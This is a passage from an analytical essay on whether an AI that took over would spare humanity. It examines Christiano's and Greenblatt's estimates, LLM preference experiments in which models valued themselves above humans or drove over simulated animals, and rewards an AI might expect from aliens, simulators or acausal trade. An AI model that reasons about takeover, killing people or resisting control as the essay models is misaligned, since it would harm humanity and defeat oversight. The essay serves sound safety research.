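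They also disagreed about how often such concern arises. Christiano's main evidence was that humans, the only highly intelligent species we know, spend well over a millionth of their resources on the interests of weaker creatures. He found it strange to be confident that AI systems would have a million times less concern than that. Yudkowsky had attributed human kindness to about ten accidents of our history, such as our need to trade favours and our use of empathy to predict one another. He concluded that minds with a different history would probably lack it.

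Whether that list supports Yudkowsky depends on how the accidents combine. As an invented example, suppose there are ten, and another kind of mind has an even chance of sharing each one. If kindness requires all ten, one mind in 1,024 will be kind, whereas if any one is enough to produce a little kindness, 1,023 in 1,024 will have some. Christiano thought the accidents looked like separate contributions that add up. Other minds would also have accidents of their own. For example, AI systems learn by imitating human writing, and developers reward them for behaving kindly.

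Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training AI systems as the systems become more intelligent. If kindness often lowered an AI's score in training, training would eventually remove it. He concluded that someone could reasonably put the chance that AIs would care slightly about us as low as 50 percent, but not as low as 10 percent.

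Competition between AIs might also remove any caring about us. An AI that spent nothing on us could grow slightly faster than one that spent something, and its copies could take over. But this effect would be extremely weak if we used only a billionth of an AI's resources. If the two kinds of AI started out equal in number and the kinder ones had a disadvantage of a billionth per generation, it would take about 700 million generations for them to fall to half the number of their rivals. Competition is a greater threat early on, when even a short delay could make an AI lose a race.

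All this concerns AI built by humans. Aliens that evolved in groups might have become kind through accidents like those that made us kind, but we can't tell whether their kindness would survive a billion years of redesigning their own minds. Their goals would also have formed without reference to humans, so they would care about us only if their concern extended to strangers.

### How Greenblatt reaches his numbers

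Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would lead to human extinction about 25 percent of the time and would kill about half of humanity on average. He starts with an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep us alive. He puts the chance that this motive is not enough at 20 percent, then lowers it to about 15 because the AI might care much more than slightly. The chance that a motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 percent. In the other 28 percent of cases, some AIs might not want rapid growth at all, so he puts the chance that industrial growth kills a large part of humanity at about 25 percent, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15 percent.

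He adds a 4 percent chance of extinction because the AI actively wants to kill people or do something just as bad to them. The struggle for power brings another 5 percent if industry has not already killed everyone. Treating these three risks as independent gives

chance of extinction = 1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 22 percent

which he rounds up to 25. If humanity avoids extinction, he expects about 35 percent of people to die anyway. His other guesses imply roughly the same figure. So the average share of people killed is

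0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 51 percent

The result depends heavily on the 85 percent. In later comments on his post, Greenblatt gave about a 35 percent chance that an AI would care enough for its own reasons. Most of his remaining hope came from the possibility that other civilisations might give the AI something in return for our survival. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industry would kill more than half of humanity to about 35 percent, and left the chance of something like extinction at about 25 percent. A reader who accepted the structure of the argument gave a 10 to 15 percent chance that an AI would have any motive to spare us, and 1 percent to concern that came from training. The reader thought the takeover would probably not have happened if developers had managed to instil real concern for humans.

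The table repeats Greenblatt's original sum with these other starting points and leaves his other assumptions unchanged.

| Chance that the AI has a motive to spare us | Chance that industry kills a large part of humanity | Overall chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 85 percent (Greenblatt's original figure) | 25 percent | 22 percent |
| 35 percent (the AI's own concern only) | 63 percent | 43 percent |
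| 12.5 percent (the middle of the reader's range) | 80 percent | 53 percent |

John Clark Levin, who also writes about AI, thinks a superintelligence is more likely to kill almost everyone or almost no one. He gives a 29 percent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in something like a zoo, an 8 percent chance that a superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. Unlike Greenblatt's figures, these include futures in which no takeover happens. If there is a takeover, Levin expects about 89 percent of people to die.

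He has several reasons to expect either very few deaths or very many. People would fight back if they saw the oceans about to boil, so an AI would either lose or have to eliminate them as a threat. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also doubts that a rogue AI would decide what to do by calculating how many galaxies it could lose. Today's systems often misbehave by slipping into a confused or malicious persona, and a more powerful one might kill people even at great risk to itself.

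Levin seems to expect almost no takeovers that leave nearly everyone alive, which is the outcome Greenblatt considers most likely. This assumes that takeovers account for all of the 29 and 8 percent and that the middle cases kill half of humanity on average. Those assumptions reproduce Levin's 89 percent, since (29 + 4) / 37 is 0.89. His point about resistance is strong for an AI that is only somewhat ahead of us. But an AI that was far ahead could disarm people before they knew they needed to resist, and we can't tell from the record of air crashes whether it would choose to.

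Both sets of numbers are personal guesses. Greenblatt's calculation is useful mainly because it shows which guess matters most. Lowering the estimated chance that the AI cares slightly about us from 85 to 35 percent nearly doubles the estimated chance of extinction, while no plausible correction to the length of the delay would matter as much if the AI is patient.

### When attention is worse than neglect

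If an AI's tiny preferences decide our fate, a tiny preference for something bad could harm us. The commenter who wrote about peaches asked why an AI that acted on slight motives would act on the one we want. It might instead act on a weak wish to make Earth beautiful, cure cancer, or create rewarding work for a personal assistant, and any of these could leave no room for people as they are now. The reader who doubted that AIs would care expected badly aimed concern to produce crude simulated humans who said "amazing work" all day.

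Greenblatt estimates about an 8 percent chance that an AI's active wishes about humans would cause many deaths. Because people feature so heavily in an AI's training, it might end up with distorted goals about them. He thinks this unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people now alive. He also mentions that an AI, or somebody paying it, might threaten and hurt people to put pressure on another party who cared about them, and he expects the results to be worse than death.

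A mind could also care about us a little without doing us any good. Humans spend some money on protecting chickens and vastly more on eating them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that we would avoid this because a mature superintelligence would have no use for us, and so no reason to keep us in bad conditions. That is plausible for uses such as labour and food, but it doesn't cover a mind whose final goal involves people, such as one that wants human praise by any means.

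An indifferent mind that needed our land would simply kill us. A mind that wanted something from us might keep us alive for as long as it could and prevent us from escaping. The second kind is probably much rarer, but a rough attempt to make an AI care about humans could make it more likely if the AI came to care strongly about us but with the wrong aim.

### What present AI systems show

Researchers have begun to measure what AI systems prefer, mostly by asking them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred, allowing only the answer "A" or "B". They also swapped the order, since a model may pick whichever option comes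 first.

They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. Their model gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much the utility varies. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ turns the result into a probability. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 84 percent of the time.

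The answers of larger models fitted this formula better. Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models produced cycles less than 1 percent of the time.

The paper reports some alarming preferences, including cases in which AIs valued themselves above humans. Comparing the fitted utilities also gives exchange rates between lives, which nobody had intended to teach the models. *value laden are llms developing their own moral code* (2025), a blog post about the research, gives the example of trading 10 American lives for one Japanese life.

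A model's answers might be consistent and still depend on the situation in which researchers ask the questions. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) repeated part of the experiment in five deployment contexts, using a shortened list of 50 outcomes that included human deaths, animal welfare and the AI's own preservation. The researchers report that the context changes a model's preferences.

A third experiment is closer to the question of slight caring because it tested what models do when being kind uses up resources. In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) had nine models drive tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took 2 units of fuel out of about 200. The tractors had enough fuel to finish the harvest without killing anything. Hitting a rock used up 10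 units, and every model avoided nearly all the rocks, so the models understood the controls.

In one version of the instructions, the researchers told the models that their team's score included morality, without defining it, and asked them to behave as a moral agent should. The models then drove over the animal in anywhere from 0.4 percent of encounters (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra) to 98.8 percent (the older GPT-4o mini). Terra also brought in the best harvest. When the researchers removed every mention of morality, all six models that reason before answering drove over the animals in more than 84 percent of encounters.

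The sacrifice involved does not fully explain these models' lack of concern. About 22 percent of the detours in the experiment required no sacrifice. If that share was the same in the runs without the moral instruction, the six models must have driven over more than a quarter of the animals they could have avoided without sacrificing anything.

Even the moral instruction worked less well when Brazilek and colleagues added four lines about how the tractor works. The rate rose from 3 to 18 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and from 4 to 39 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Irrelevant text of the same length had no such effect. All nine models also killed wild animals more often than farm animals, which suggests that they were partly protecting the farmer's property.

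The animals were only words on a grid, and a model might treat a real pig differently, even though it was told to act as though the shift were real. The results are also consistent with Christiano's estimate. A typical detour used about 1 percent of a tractor's fuel, which is ten million times the one-billionth share he was discussing, so a model that refused to make the detour could still care enough to give up that much smaller share.

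The experiments reveal little about what a superintelligence would want, and nothing about what aliens would want. Developers may train a superintelligence in quite different ways, and it might revise its goals after thinking about them for longer than any present system can. The effect of the instructions is more worrying than any single kill rate, because most of the concern in the tractor experiment appeared only when people asked for it. After a takeover, an AI would no longer have to follow people's instructions.

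## Could the existence of other powerful minds protect us?

An AI that cared nothing for us might still keep us alive if somebody else gave it a reason to. Most of Greenblatt's remaining hope of surviving a takeover came from this possibility. The AI might meet aliens who would trade for living or recorded humans. It might suspect that it is inside a simulation run by a civilisation that rewards mercy. It might strike a bargain with minds that it can predict but never contact, called acausal trade. Or it might treat its own choice as evidence of how similar minds elsewhere choose, and spare us because it hopes they will be considerate too.

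All of these ideas depend on the AI giving up so little by sparing us that a small or unlikely reward is enough. Some require only ordinary reasoning about chances and rewards, while others work only if the AI accepts a disputed theory of rational choice.

### Aliens who would pay

An AI that took over Earth might preserve humans so that it could later sell them to aliens. It would scan people's brains or keep some people alive, and then spread through space. Eventually it might meet a civilisation that disliked seeing other species wiped out. The aliens could offer matter or territory in exchange for the humans and give them somewhere to live. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares accepted that an AI might plausibly save our brain-states and sell them to aliens.

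Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI sees a 1 percent chance of meeting aliens who would give it the equivalent of a billionth (10⁻⁹) of its resources in exchange for scans of humans. That chance is worth 10⁻¹¹ of its resources. Greenblatt guesses that preserving people only as software might use about 10⁻¹², so the AI should make the scans. Keeping people physically alive might use 10⁻⁹, which would be worthwhile only if the aliens gave about a hundred times as much for living humans as for scans. The prospect of trade is therefore more likely to lead the AI to scan people than to keep them physically alive.

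A reader of Soares's post asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI to want humans in a zoo, and suggested that there may be more of them. If one civilisation in a thousand cared about us and the AI met 3,000, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one of those it met cared about us.

The AI would have to wait a long time for its reward. Matolcsi (2024) reasons in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light-years away, because otherwise they would already have reached Earth. If they and the AI spread towards each other at nearly the speed of light, they would meet after about 50 million years. An AI that valued a reward even a millionth less for each year of waiting would see almost no value in this one. We would also have to rely on the buyers being kind, since an indifferent AI would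 sell to whoever offered the most.

### A test that the AI cannot recognise

Matolcsi imagines that humanity solves the alignment problem and comes to control much of the universe. Our descendants use a small part of the universe to simulate many societies that are about to build AI. They make the simulations so convincing that an AI just clever enough to take over its world can't tell whether that world is real. When an AI takes over, our descendants watch how it treats the people there.

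To pass the test, the AI must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave the humans unharmed. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to make this commitment before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it fails, it can expect at most a computer to run on.

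An AI that had really taken over Earth would face the same choice. In Matolcsi's example, an AI that spares us loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is a test. An AI that wants as many planets as possible should spare us if it thinks the chance of a test is more than one in eleven. It could still conquer the rest of the universe. Its earlier commitment to spare us would bind it even if it later became certain that nobody had been testing it.

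The reward can be a small part of the universe even if the AI thinks a test is unlikely. Let c be the share of its resources that the AI loses by sparing us, p the chance that it is in a test, and r the promised reward as a share of the same resources. The AI should spare us if

p × r > (1 − p) × c

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that sparing us takes 10⁻⁹ of the AI's resources and the chance of a test is 0.001. For sparing us to be worthwhile, the reward must then exceed 999 × 10⁻⁹ of its resources, which is roughly a thousand times what the AI gives up but only about a millionth of what it could own. A waiter reasons the same way if he is polite to every diner because one in a thousand may be a restaurant critic.

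An AI that cared mainly about its own survival would be easier to persuade, because one planet would mean little to it. Matolcsi suggests guaranteeing its survival if it hands power to a successor that shares human goals. It would have a 50 percent chance of survival if it only spared people, and at most a 25 percent chance if it harmed them unnecessarily.

Soares doubts that an AI would mistake a simulation for reality, because the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation we could run. To test this, an AI could set itself problems that only a very powerful computer could solve. This is a strong objection to simulations built by people today, but Matolcsi's simulators would have the resources of many galaxies, and they could interfere with the AI's senses and even its thinking. They could, for example, make it underestimate how often civilisations like ours succeed,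 so an AI that knew this could not fully trust its estimate.

### Could the winners afford it?

How much the simulators would have to pay depends on how often civilisations like ours keep control of their AI. Suppose that F civilisations lose control for each one that succeeds, and that each successful civilisation runs N tests. If the AI thinks it is equally likely to be any of the AIs in its position, its chance of being in a test is N / (N + F). Putting this into the earlier formula gives

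N × r > F × c

The left side is the total reward that each successful civilisation must be ready to give. Running more tests lets it offer less in each one but doesn't reduce the total. If sparing us takes 10⁻⁹ of an AI's resources and there are 100 failures for every success, each successful civilisation must set aside 10⁻⁷ of its resources. Matolcsi thinks enough people care about their families' survival that they could quite easily raise one part in ten million, so this example would be near the limit.

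He also estimates that if aliens were expanding towards the AI, delay would lose it no more than one part in a hundred million a year. About three parts in a hundred million would be more accurate, because volume depends on the cube of distance. If the AI lost a full year, a budget of 10⁻⁷ would cover only about three failures for every success.

Soares suspects that success is much rarer than that. Someone might give humanity a 20 percent chance because she doesn't know how hard the problem is, but that doesn't mean a fifth of the worlds like ours succeed. The problem might be so hard that almost none do. He considers a case in which success takes 75 lucky coin tosses in a row. There would then be about 4 × 10²² failures for every success, and the payment in the example would be nearly 40 trillion times everything the successful civilisation owned.

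Matolcsi replies that the payers need not share our history up to the present. A civilisation that differed from ours 200 years ago might have been much better prepared and could still think of the same plan. This makes the extreme case less likely, but nobody knows the real ratio.

A successful civilisation would also need a reason to spend resources on these simulations. By then its own people are safe, and the simulations can't change what happens in worlds it will never reach. It might run them to keep a promise, or because it accepted a less common theory of rational choice. An AI that expected everyone to break such promises would have no reason to expect to be tested.

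### Bargaining with minds out of reach

Those theories disagree about a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. A predictor places $1,000 in an open box. It also puts $1 million in a closed box, but only if it has predicted that you will leave the $1,000 behind. The money is already in place when you choose, so taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more than taking the closed box alone. Yet people who take only the closed box usually leave much richer.

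*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) explains the two main theories. Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the act that gives you the best range of outcomes. Under causal decision theory, you should do the same while holding fixed everything outside your control. A follower of the causal theory takes both boxes, while a follower of the evidential theory leaves the $1,000. Isaacs and Levinstein think it is far from clear that the evidential policy is irrational. Followers of functional decision theory, a newer theory that Yudkowsky and Soares favour, also leave the $1,000. They choose as if they were also settling what an accurate predictor of their reasoning would have concluded.

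If the predictor is right with probability a, people who leave the small prize do better on average when

(2a − 1) × large prize > small prize

With prizes of $1 million and $1,000, the predictor needs to be right only a little more than 50.05 percent of the time.

In acausal trade, an AI would spare Earth in return for something it values more, though neither side ever hears from the other or sees it keep its word. A distant civilisation works out what kinds of AI are likely to arise elsewhere and which of them would spare their makers. If it predicts that an AI would do so, it fills some planets in its own region with whatever that AI wants, such as paperclips. The AI works out that such civilisations probably exist, and leaves Earth alone because it wants them to have predicted that it would. If they offer ten planets of paperclips for one Earth, the AI gains by sparing Earth only if they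 predict its choice correctly more than 55 percent of the time.

Both sides can gain if one of them has less need for extra resources. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, observes that humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of a hundred. A civilisation with similar preferences could give up a few planets quite easily, whereas an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would value its last planet as much as its first.

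Humans would be poor partners in such a trade because we are bad at predicting AIs. Soares imagines people who have an AI locked in a box and will release it only if they expect it to share the universe. The AI would get more by appearing honest and then keeping everything. To prevent this, people would have to understand its mind well enough to tell whether it was honest, and he thinks anyone who could do that could probably build a safe AI instead.

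Asking for less would not necessarily help. Soares estimates that a star system is about one part in 10²⁴ of the resources an AI could reach, so even a tiny chance that the humans understood the AI might seem to justify giving them one. He replies that a superintelligence could study those humans and become sure, to about one part in 10²⁴, that they had not understood it. A distant superintelligence might predict our AI much better than we could, but would have to do so without ever observing it.

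### Choosing as similar minds choose

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) proposes a kind of cooperation in which nobody needs to predict a particular partner. It starts with a game based on one by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives each of the other players $2, while defecting gives the defector $5. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting. But each player gets $38 if they all cooperate and only $5 if they all defect.

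The organiser tells the players that they think alike about puzzles of this kind. A player who decides to cooperate therefore has evidence that the others will too. If d is the amount by which this raises each other player's chance of cooperating, an evidential reasoner should cooperate when

19 × $2 × d > $5

This requires d to be more than about 13 percentage points. Exact copies would easily meet this condition, but twenty strangers might not.

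Oesterheld applies the idea to a universe, or set of universes, so large that it contains many minds that reason alike but want different things. In his example, an agent that cares only about reducing suffering can either reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 to that agent, or create a happy and interesting society, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere. Far away, an agent that cares about art can relieve a great deal of suffering while setting back its own goals only a little. If the first agent creates the society, it has evidence that the second will relieve the suffering.

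In *Invitation to comment on a draft*, Oesterheld explains that an agent may help another that can never help it in return, because this makes it more likely that somebody in a similar position will help the first agent. An AI could therefore have a reason to spare a species with nothing to offer. Christiano thought this kind of cooperation was enough to make an AI care very slightly about anything that matters a lot to any evolved civilisation. Soares said it had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely.

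The AI would be serving the goals of distant cooperators, so it would spare us only if enough of them wanted species like ours to survive. It would also have to know roughly what they wanted and care about what happened in places it could never visit. An AI that values paperclips wherever they exist would care about such places, but one that wants only to protect its own reward signal would not. If an AI thought that only near-copies with its own goals reasoned as it did, their cooperation would give it no reason to consider anyone else's goals.

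The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, now says the subject is not one of its research priorities, although its *Overview* lists work on the subject up to 2025.

| Reason to spare us | What the AI must believe | Theory of choice it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Alien buyers | It may meet somebody who will pay for humans | Ordinary expected utility |
| Simulated test | Its world may be a test that rewards mercy | Ordinary expected utility |
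| Acausal trade | Distant minds predict its choice and reward mercy | Evidential, functional or similar |
| Correlated choice | Distant minds reason as it does, and some want species like ours to survive | Evidential, functional or similar |

We can't assume that a superintelligence would accept one of the less common decision theories. *On Functional Decision Theory* argues that in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where you can see the money before you choose, taking both boxes is rational even though people who take one usually end up richer. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* adds that agents who follow such theories will not necessarily acquire more resources than others. Training and competition might therefore produce a very capable AI that ignored distant minds. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt notes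 that simulations could influence even an AI that was naive about decision theory, which makes them the more practical way to offer it a deal.

### Norms among powerful minds

Powerful minds might also share rules of conduct, which a new superintelligence would have reason to follow. Bostrom uses the term "cosmic host" for the being or beings whose preferences and agreements dominate on the largest scale. These might be old civilisations, superintelligences, simulators or gods. He thinks the host probably exists, since the universe may be infinite, there may be many universes, or we may be living in a simulation.

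Bostrom describes several ways members of the host could come to share norms. Advanced societies might develop the same values as they redesign themselves. They could work out rules when they meet, much as countries do, or might predict one another's behaviour and adjust their own if they cannot meet. Such predictions could let the host influence places it does not control, because it could reward or penalise a newcomer by changing something the newcomer cares about elsewhere. The newcomer might also come within the host's reach later. A superintelligence that expected either would have a selfish reason to follow the host's norms.

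It is much less clear that the rules would protect us. Bostrom suggests that the host may care about the welfare of individuals in places it doesn't control, but his paper is mainly about what humanity owes the host. He argues that we should build an AI that respects the host's norms instead of insisting on our own. He mentions one voting scheme that gives each civilisation one vote and another that gives one vote per joule of available energy. If votes depended on energy use, a civilisation that captured all the light of a star like the Sun would have about 19 trillion votes for each of ours.

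Bostrom considers a host made up mostly of AIs that developed goals their makers did not intend. If such AIs usually ended up with the same goal, the host might prefer that we fail to control ours. A norm shared by all powerful minds could then be a reason not to help us keep control.

He also notes that some selfish reasons to follow norms depend on uncertainty, which a better-informed mind might no longer have. An AI might behave well while it feared the host but stop once it was confident that nobody could reward or punish it. Matolcsi tries to avoid this problem by requiring the AI to commit early.

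*What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that Bostrom's idea needs better support for its assumptions about what advanced AIs would want, whether aliens are rational and expansionist, and whether AIs and aliens would come to think alike.

Norms could restrain an old alien civilisation more easily than simulated tests could. It might have had powerful neighbours for millions of years and learned to respect their rules. But it would be much harder to fool than a young AI, and our descendants might not know enough about it to build a convincing simulation.

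### Why would anyone pay for us?

Soares has argued at length that an AI would not be generous just because it followed functional decision theory, the theory he favours. An agent that follows the theory leaves the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem only because doing so makes it richer. If the predictor had filled the boxes without considering the agent's choice, the agent would take both. An AI that wanted paperclips would likewise spare us only if somebody would give it something in return.

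He then asks who would trade with the AI for our survival, and why. Simulators and distant minds could want an AI to do many other things, such as build giant gold obelisks, and those who wanted us to survive would have to offer it more than all the others did. Friendly minds could also get more from their resources by creating happy civilisations in their own regions than by trading for one with an AI that wanted the whole universe.

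Some proposals fail because the AI would get more by refusing. Suppose we ask an AI for half the universe and promise to use our half to simulate the AI many times, rewarding the copies with 1 percent of the universe if they agree. Soares points out that the AI would have the whole universe if it refused, but only 51 percent if it agreed. Matolcsi accepts this, but under his own plan we would ask for one planet, and the reward would come from worlds where humans never lost control.

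Soares also doubts that a successful civilisation could guess what to offer, because different failures would produce AIs with different goals. This is a problem for a civilisation that has to imagine the AIs it would trade with, but one running simulations could learn an AI's goals by watching it.

The remaining dispute is about what successful humans would do with their wealth. Soares guessed that they would prefer to spend it on their own world. Matolcsi acknowledges that giving up several planets to save one is a bad trade for a total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible across all worlds. But he thinks many people would make the trade simply because they do not want their friends and their friends' children to be killed. He promises to contribute himself. He would give ten planets to an AI that left people alone, with deductions for anyone it killed during the takeover,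 and two to an AI that left only some people alive and free, or that killed everyone but ran their scanned minds in a virtual world.

Matolcsi argues convincingly that a few willing people might be enough. An online promise is weak evidence of what anyone would do with a galaxy, but the AI need not be confident that Matolcsi will keep his. In the invented example, a one in a thousand chance was enough. But he accepts that an AI might refuse to give up a real planet for a reward from simulators it had never seen.

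The reward would also do little to save lives during the takeover. In the example, the promise is worth only 0.001 × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁹, of the AI's resources. If killing a million people made its victory more likely by even two parts in a billion, the AI would do better to kill them.

### Rewards for cruelty, and threats

Simulators might reward the opposite of mercy. Soares sees no particular reason to expect them to favour kindness, and suggests that they might instead reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well or for filling the universe with corkscrews. Suppose the AI sees a chance p of a test that rewards sparing us and a chance q of a test that gives the same reward for killing us. If both chances are small, it should spare us only if

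(p − q) × r > c, approximately

If p is 0.001 and q is 0.0009, the reward must be about 10⁻⁵ of the AI's resources, ten times as much as before. If q were larger than p, the AI would have a reason to kill us even if sparing us used no resources.

Matolcsi answers that humanity's descendants would have an especially good reason to recreate the moment when Earth built its first superintelligence. This makes the simulators more likely to be friendly than a random selection of possible simulators would be. But an AI that had taken over might also want to recreate that moment. Matolcsi admits that an AI concerned with its own survival might plan to conquer the universe, simulate its early life many times and reward every copy.

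Even reliably kind simulators would not protect us from every AI. Matolcsi would not let them create an AI that could never be glad to exist, so an AI that found its life constantly miserable could conclude that such simulators were not testing it and that it could safely kill us.

Anyone who can promise an AI a reward through a simulation or a prediction can also threaten it. Soares expects an advanced AI to ignore threats, because agents that give in to them invite more. Matolcsi opposes making threats, mainly on moral grounds. He argues that his plan doesn't involve one, since an AI that fails the test can still retire peacefully on a server. An AI that wanted the whole universe might still see that offer as a threat.

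Others could use the same channels to hold people hostage, as Greenblatt feared. A distant civilisation that would predictably give up resources to keep humans alive would be an obvious target for such threats. It could discourage them by refusing to give hostage-takers anything, but it would then need to tell hostage-takers apart from AIs that only wanted compensation for leaving Earth alone.

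## What does it show that nobody has contacted or attacked us?

Nobody has detected any of the distant minds that might buy humans from an AI or reward it for sparing them. Schneider inferred that such minds are not interested in us, because otherwise "we probably wouldn't be here".

This inference holds only if somebody was close enough to act and if being interested in us means wanting to use or remove us. Schneider's explanation is one of at least five that fit the silence.

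| Explanation | What it would tell us about their attitude |
|---|---|
| Nobody is near | Nothing |
| They do not know of us | Nothing, since they have had no chance to show one |
| They know of us and ignore us | They are indifferent, or at least see no reason to act |
| They watch us in secret | They are interested, though not necessarily kind |
| They have not arrived yet | Nothing, since they could be kind, indifferent or hostile |

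### Updating on the silence

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much the silence should change our minds. We multiply the probability we gave each explanation beforehand by the chance of silence if that explanation were true, then divide each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose we start with invented probabilities of 0.6 that nobody is near, 0.2 that we have indifferent neighbours and 0.2 that we have hostile ones. If nobody is near, silence is certain. Indifferent neighbours might have revealed themselves by accident, so we put their chance of silence at 0.9. Hostile neighbours would probably have attacked, so we put theirs at 0.05. Multiplying each starting probability by its chance of silence gives 0.6, 0.18 and 0.01. Dividing each result by their total, 0.79, gives about 0.76 for nobody near, 0.23 for indifferent neighbours and 0.01 for hostile ones.

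On these numbers, Schneider is right that we probably don't have hostile neighbours. But the probability of indifferent neighbours has risen only from 0.20 to 0.23. Most of the fall in the probability of hostile neighbours is matched by a rise in the probability that nobody is near.

The result also depends on the figure of 0.05, which assumes that hostile neighbours knew of us and had time to get here. Suppose our radio signals have been travelling for a century, and aliens launched a ship at a tenth of the speed of light as soon as they received them. The ship would need ten years for each year the signals took, so it could have arrived by now only from within about nine light-years, a region with roughly ten stars. If hostile neighbours probably live farther away and have no probes here, the chance of silence given that they exist might be 0.8 instead of 0.05. The probability of hostile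 neighbours would then fall only from 0.20 to 0.17.

### Can we learn anything from having survived?

Destroyed civilisations can't observe anything, so if hostile aliens kill everyone they find, every surviving observer sees silence, just as they would if the galaxy were empty. Some people conclude that we can't infer anything from our survival about how hostile the galaxy is. They compare us to a fisherman whose net has large holes, who would catch only large fish however many small fish the lake contained.

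Others compare us to a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty and survives because every shot misses. He could not have observed his own death, but his survival still needs an explanation, and it is far more likely if the squad meant to miss.

The dispute is about how to reason from our own existence. Suppose our galaxy is equally likely to be peaceful or hostile, and would produce 1,000 young civilisations either way. All of them would survive in a peaceful galaxy, but only 50 would in a hostile one. Under the self-indication assumption, we should reason as if we had been picked at random from all the civilisations that might have survived. Since 1,000 of those 1,050 are in the peaceful galaxy, we should be about 95 percent confident that ours is peaceful. On a rival view, we should compare ourselves only with the survivors in whichever galaxy is real. Every survivor would find itself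 alive in either case, so our own survival leaves the odds even.

The comparison with the prisoner is most convincing for recent dangers. Someone who predicted in 1930 that radio would bring an attack within a century has been wrong so far. The comparison is less convincing for older dangers, because nobody was here to make predictions a billion years ago, when aliens could have sterilised the planet.

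The selection effect is also limited to complete destruction. Aliens who enslaved people or took half of our sunlight would leave witnesses, so the absence of such events is ordinary evidence.

The table shows how these choices affect the example. In the last column, hostile aliens leave no witnesses and survival does not count as evidence, so their chance of silence is 1.

| | Before | Hostile neighbours would have attacked | They have probably not had time | Survival does not count |
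|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody near | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Near and indifferent | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Near and hostile | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Indifference gains almost nothing in any column, so the silence is poor support for Schneider's view even if we ignore the selection effect.

### Perhaps nobody is near

The starting figure of 0.6 is only an illustration, but there have been serious attempts to estimate how likely we are to be alone. The Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is the conflict between the expectation that the universe should be full of civilisations and the lack of any sign of them. The expectation usually comes from the Drake equation:

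N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

N is the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy. R* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the share of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets in each such system. The next three factors are the share of those planets that develop life, the share of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the share of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

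Researchers often estimate the number of civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying several factors, using a single best guess for each. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that this creates the paradox by hiding how little we know. In their simplified example, the chance of a civilisation arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. If we guess 0.1 for every factor, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of it having none would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21 percent of the time, because a few low factors can make the product tiny.

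"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses ranges meant to reflect current science. The largest uncertainty by far is how easily life begins, which the paper allows to vary over a huge number of orders of magnitude. The average result is 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, but the median is only 0.32. Before accounting for our failure to detect anyone, the paper estimates a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

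These figures rest partly on their own judgment about the origin of life. When they instead recombined other researchers' published estimates, the chances were about 30 and 10 percent, which is still high enough to make an empty galaxy unsurprising.

The silence raises the chance that we are alone in the galaxy to between 53 and 99.6 percent, depending on what we count as evidence. The lowest figure is based on finding no signals from 1,000 nearby stars. The highest is based on the apparent lack of settlement in our part of the galaxy, although a single civilisation might have had time to settle all of it. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe ranges from 39 to 85 percent. If civilisations have been hiding, or we can't recognise them, the silence is weaker evidence and raises these chances less.

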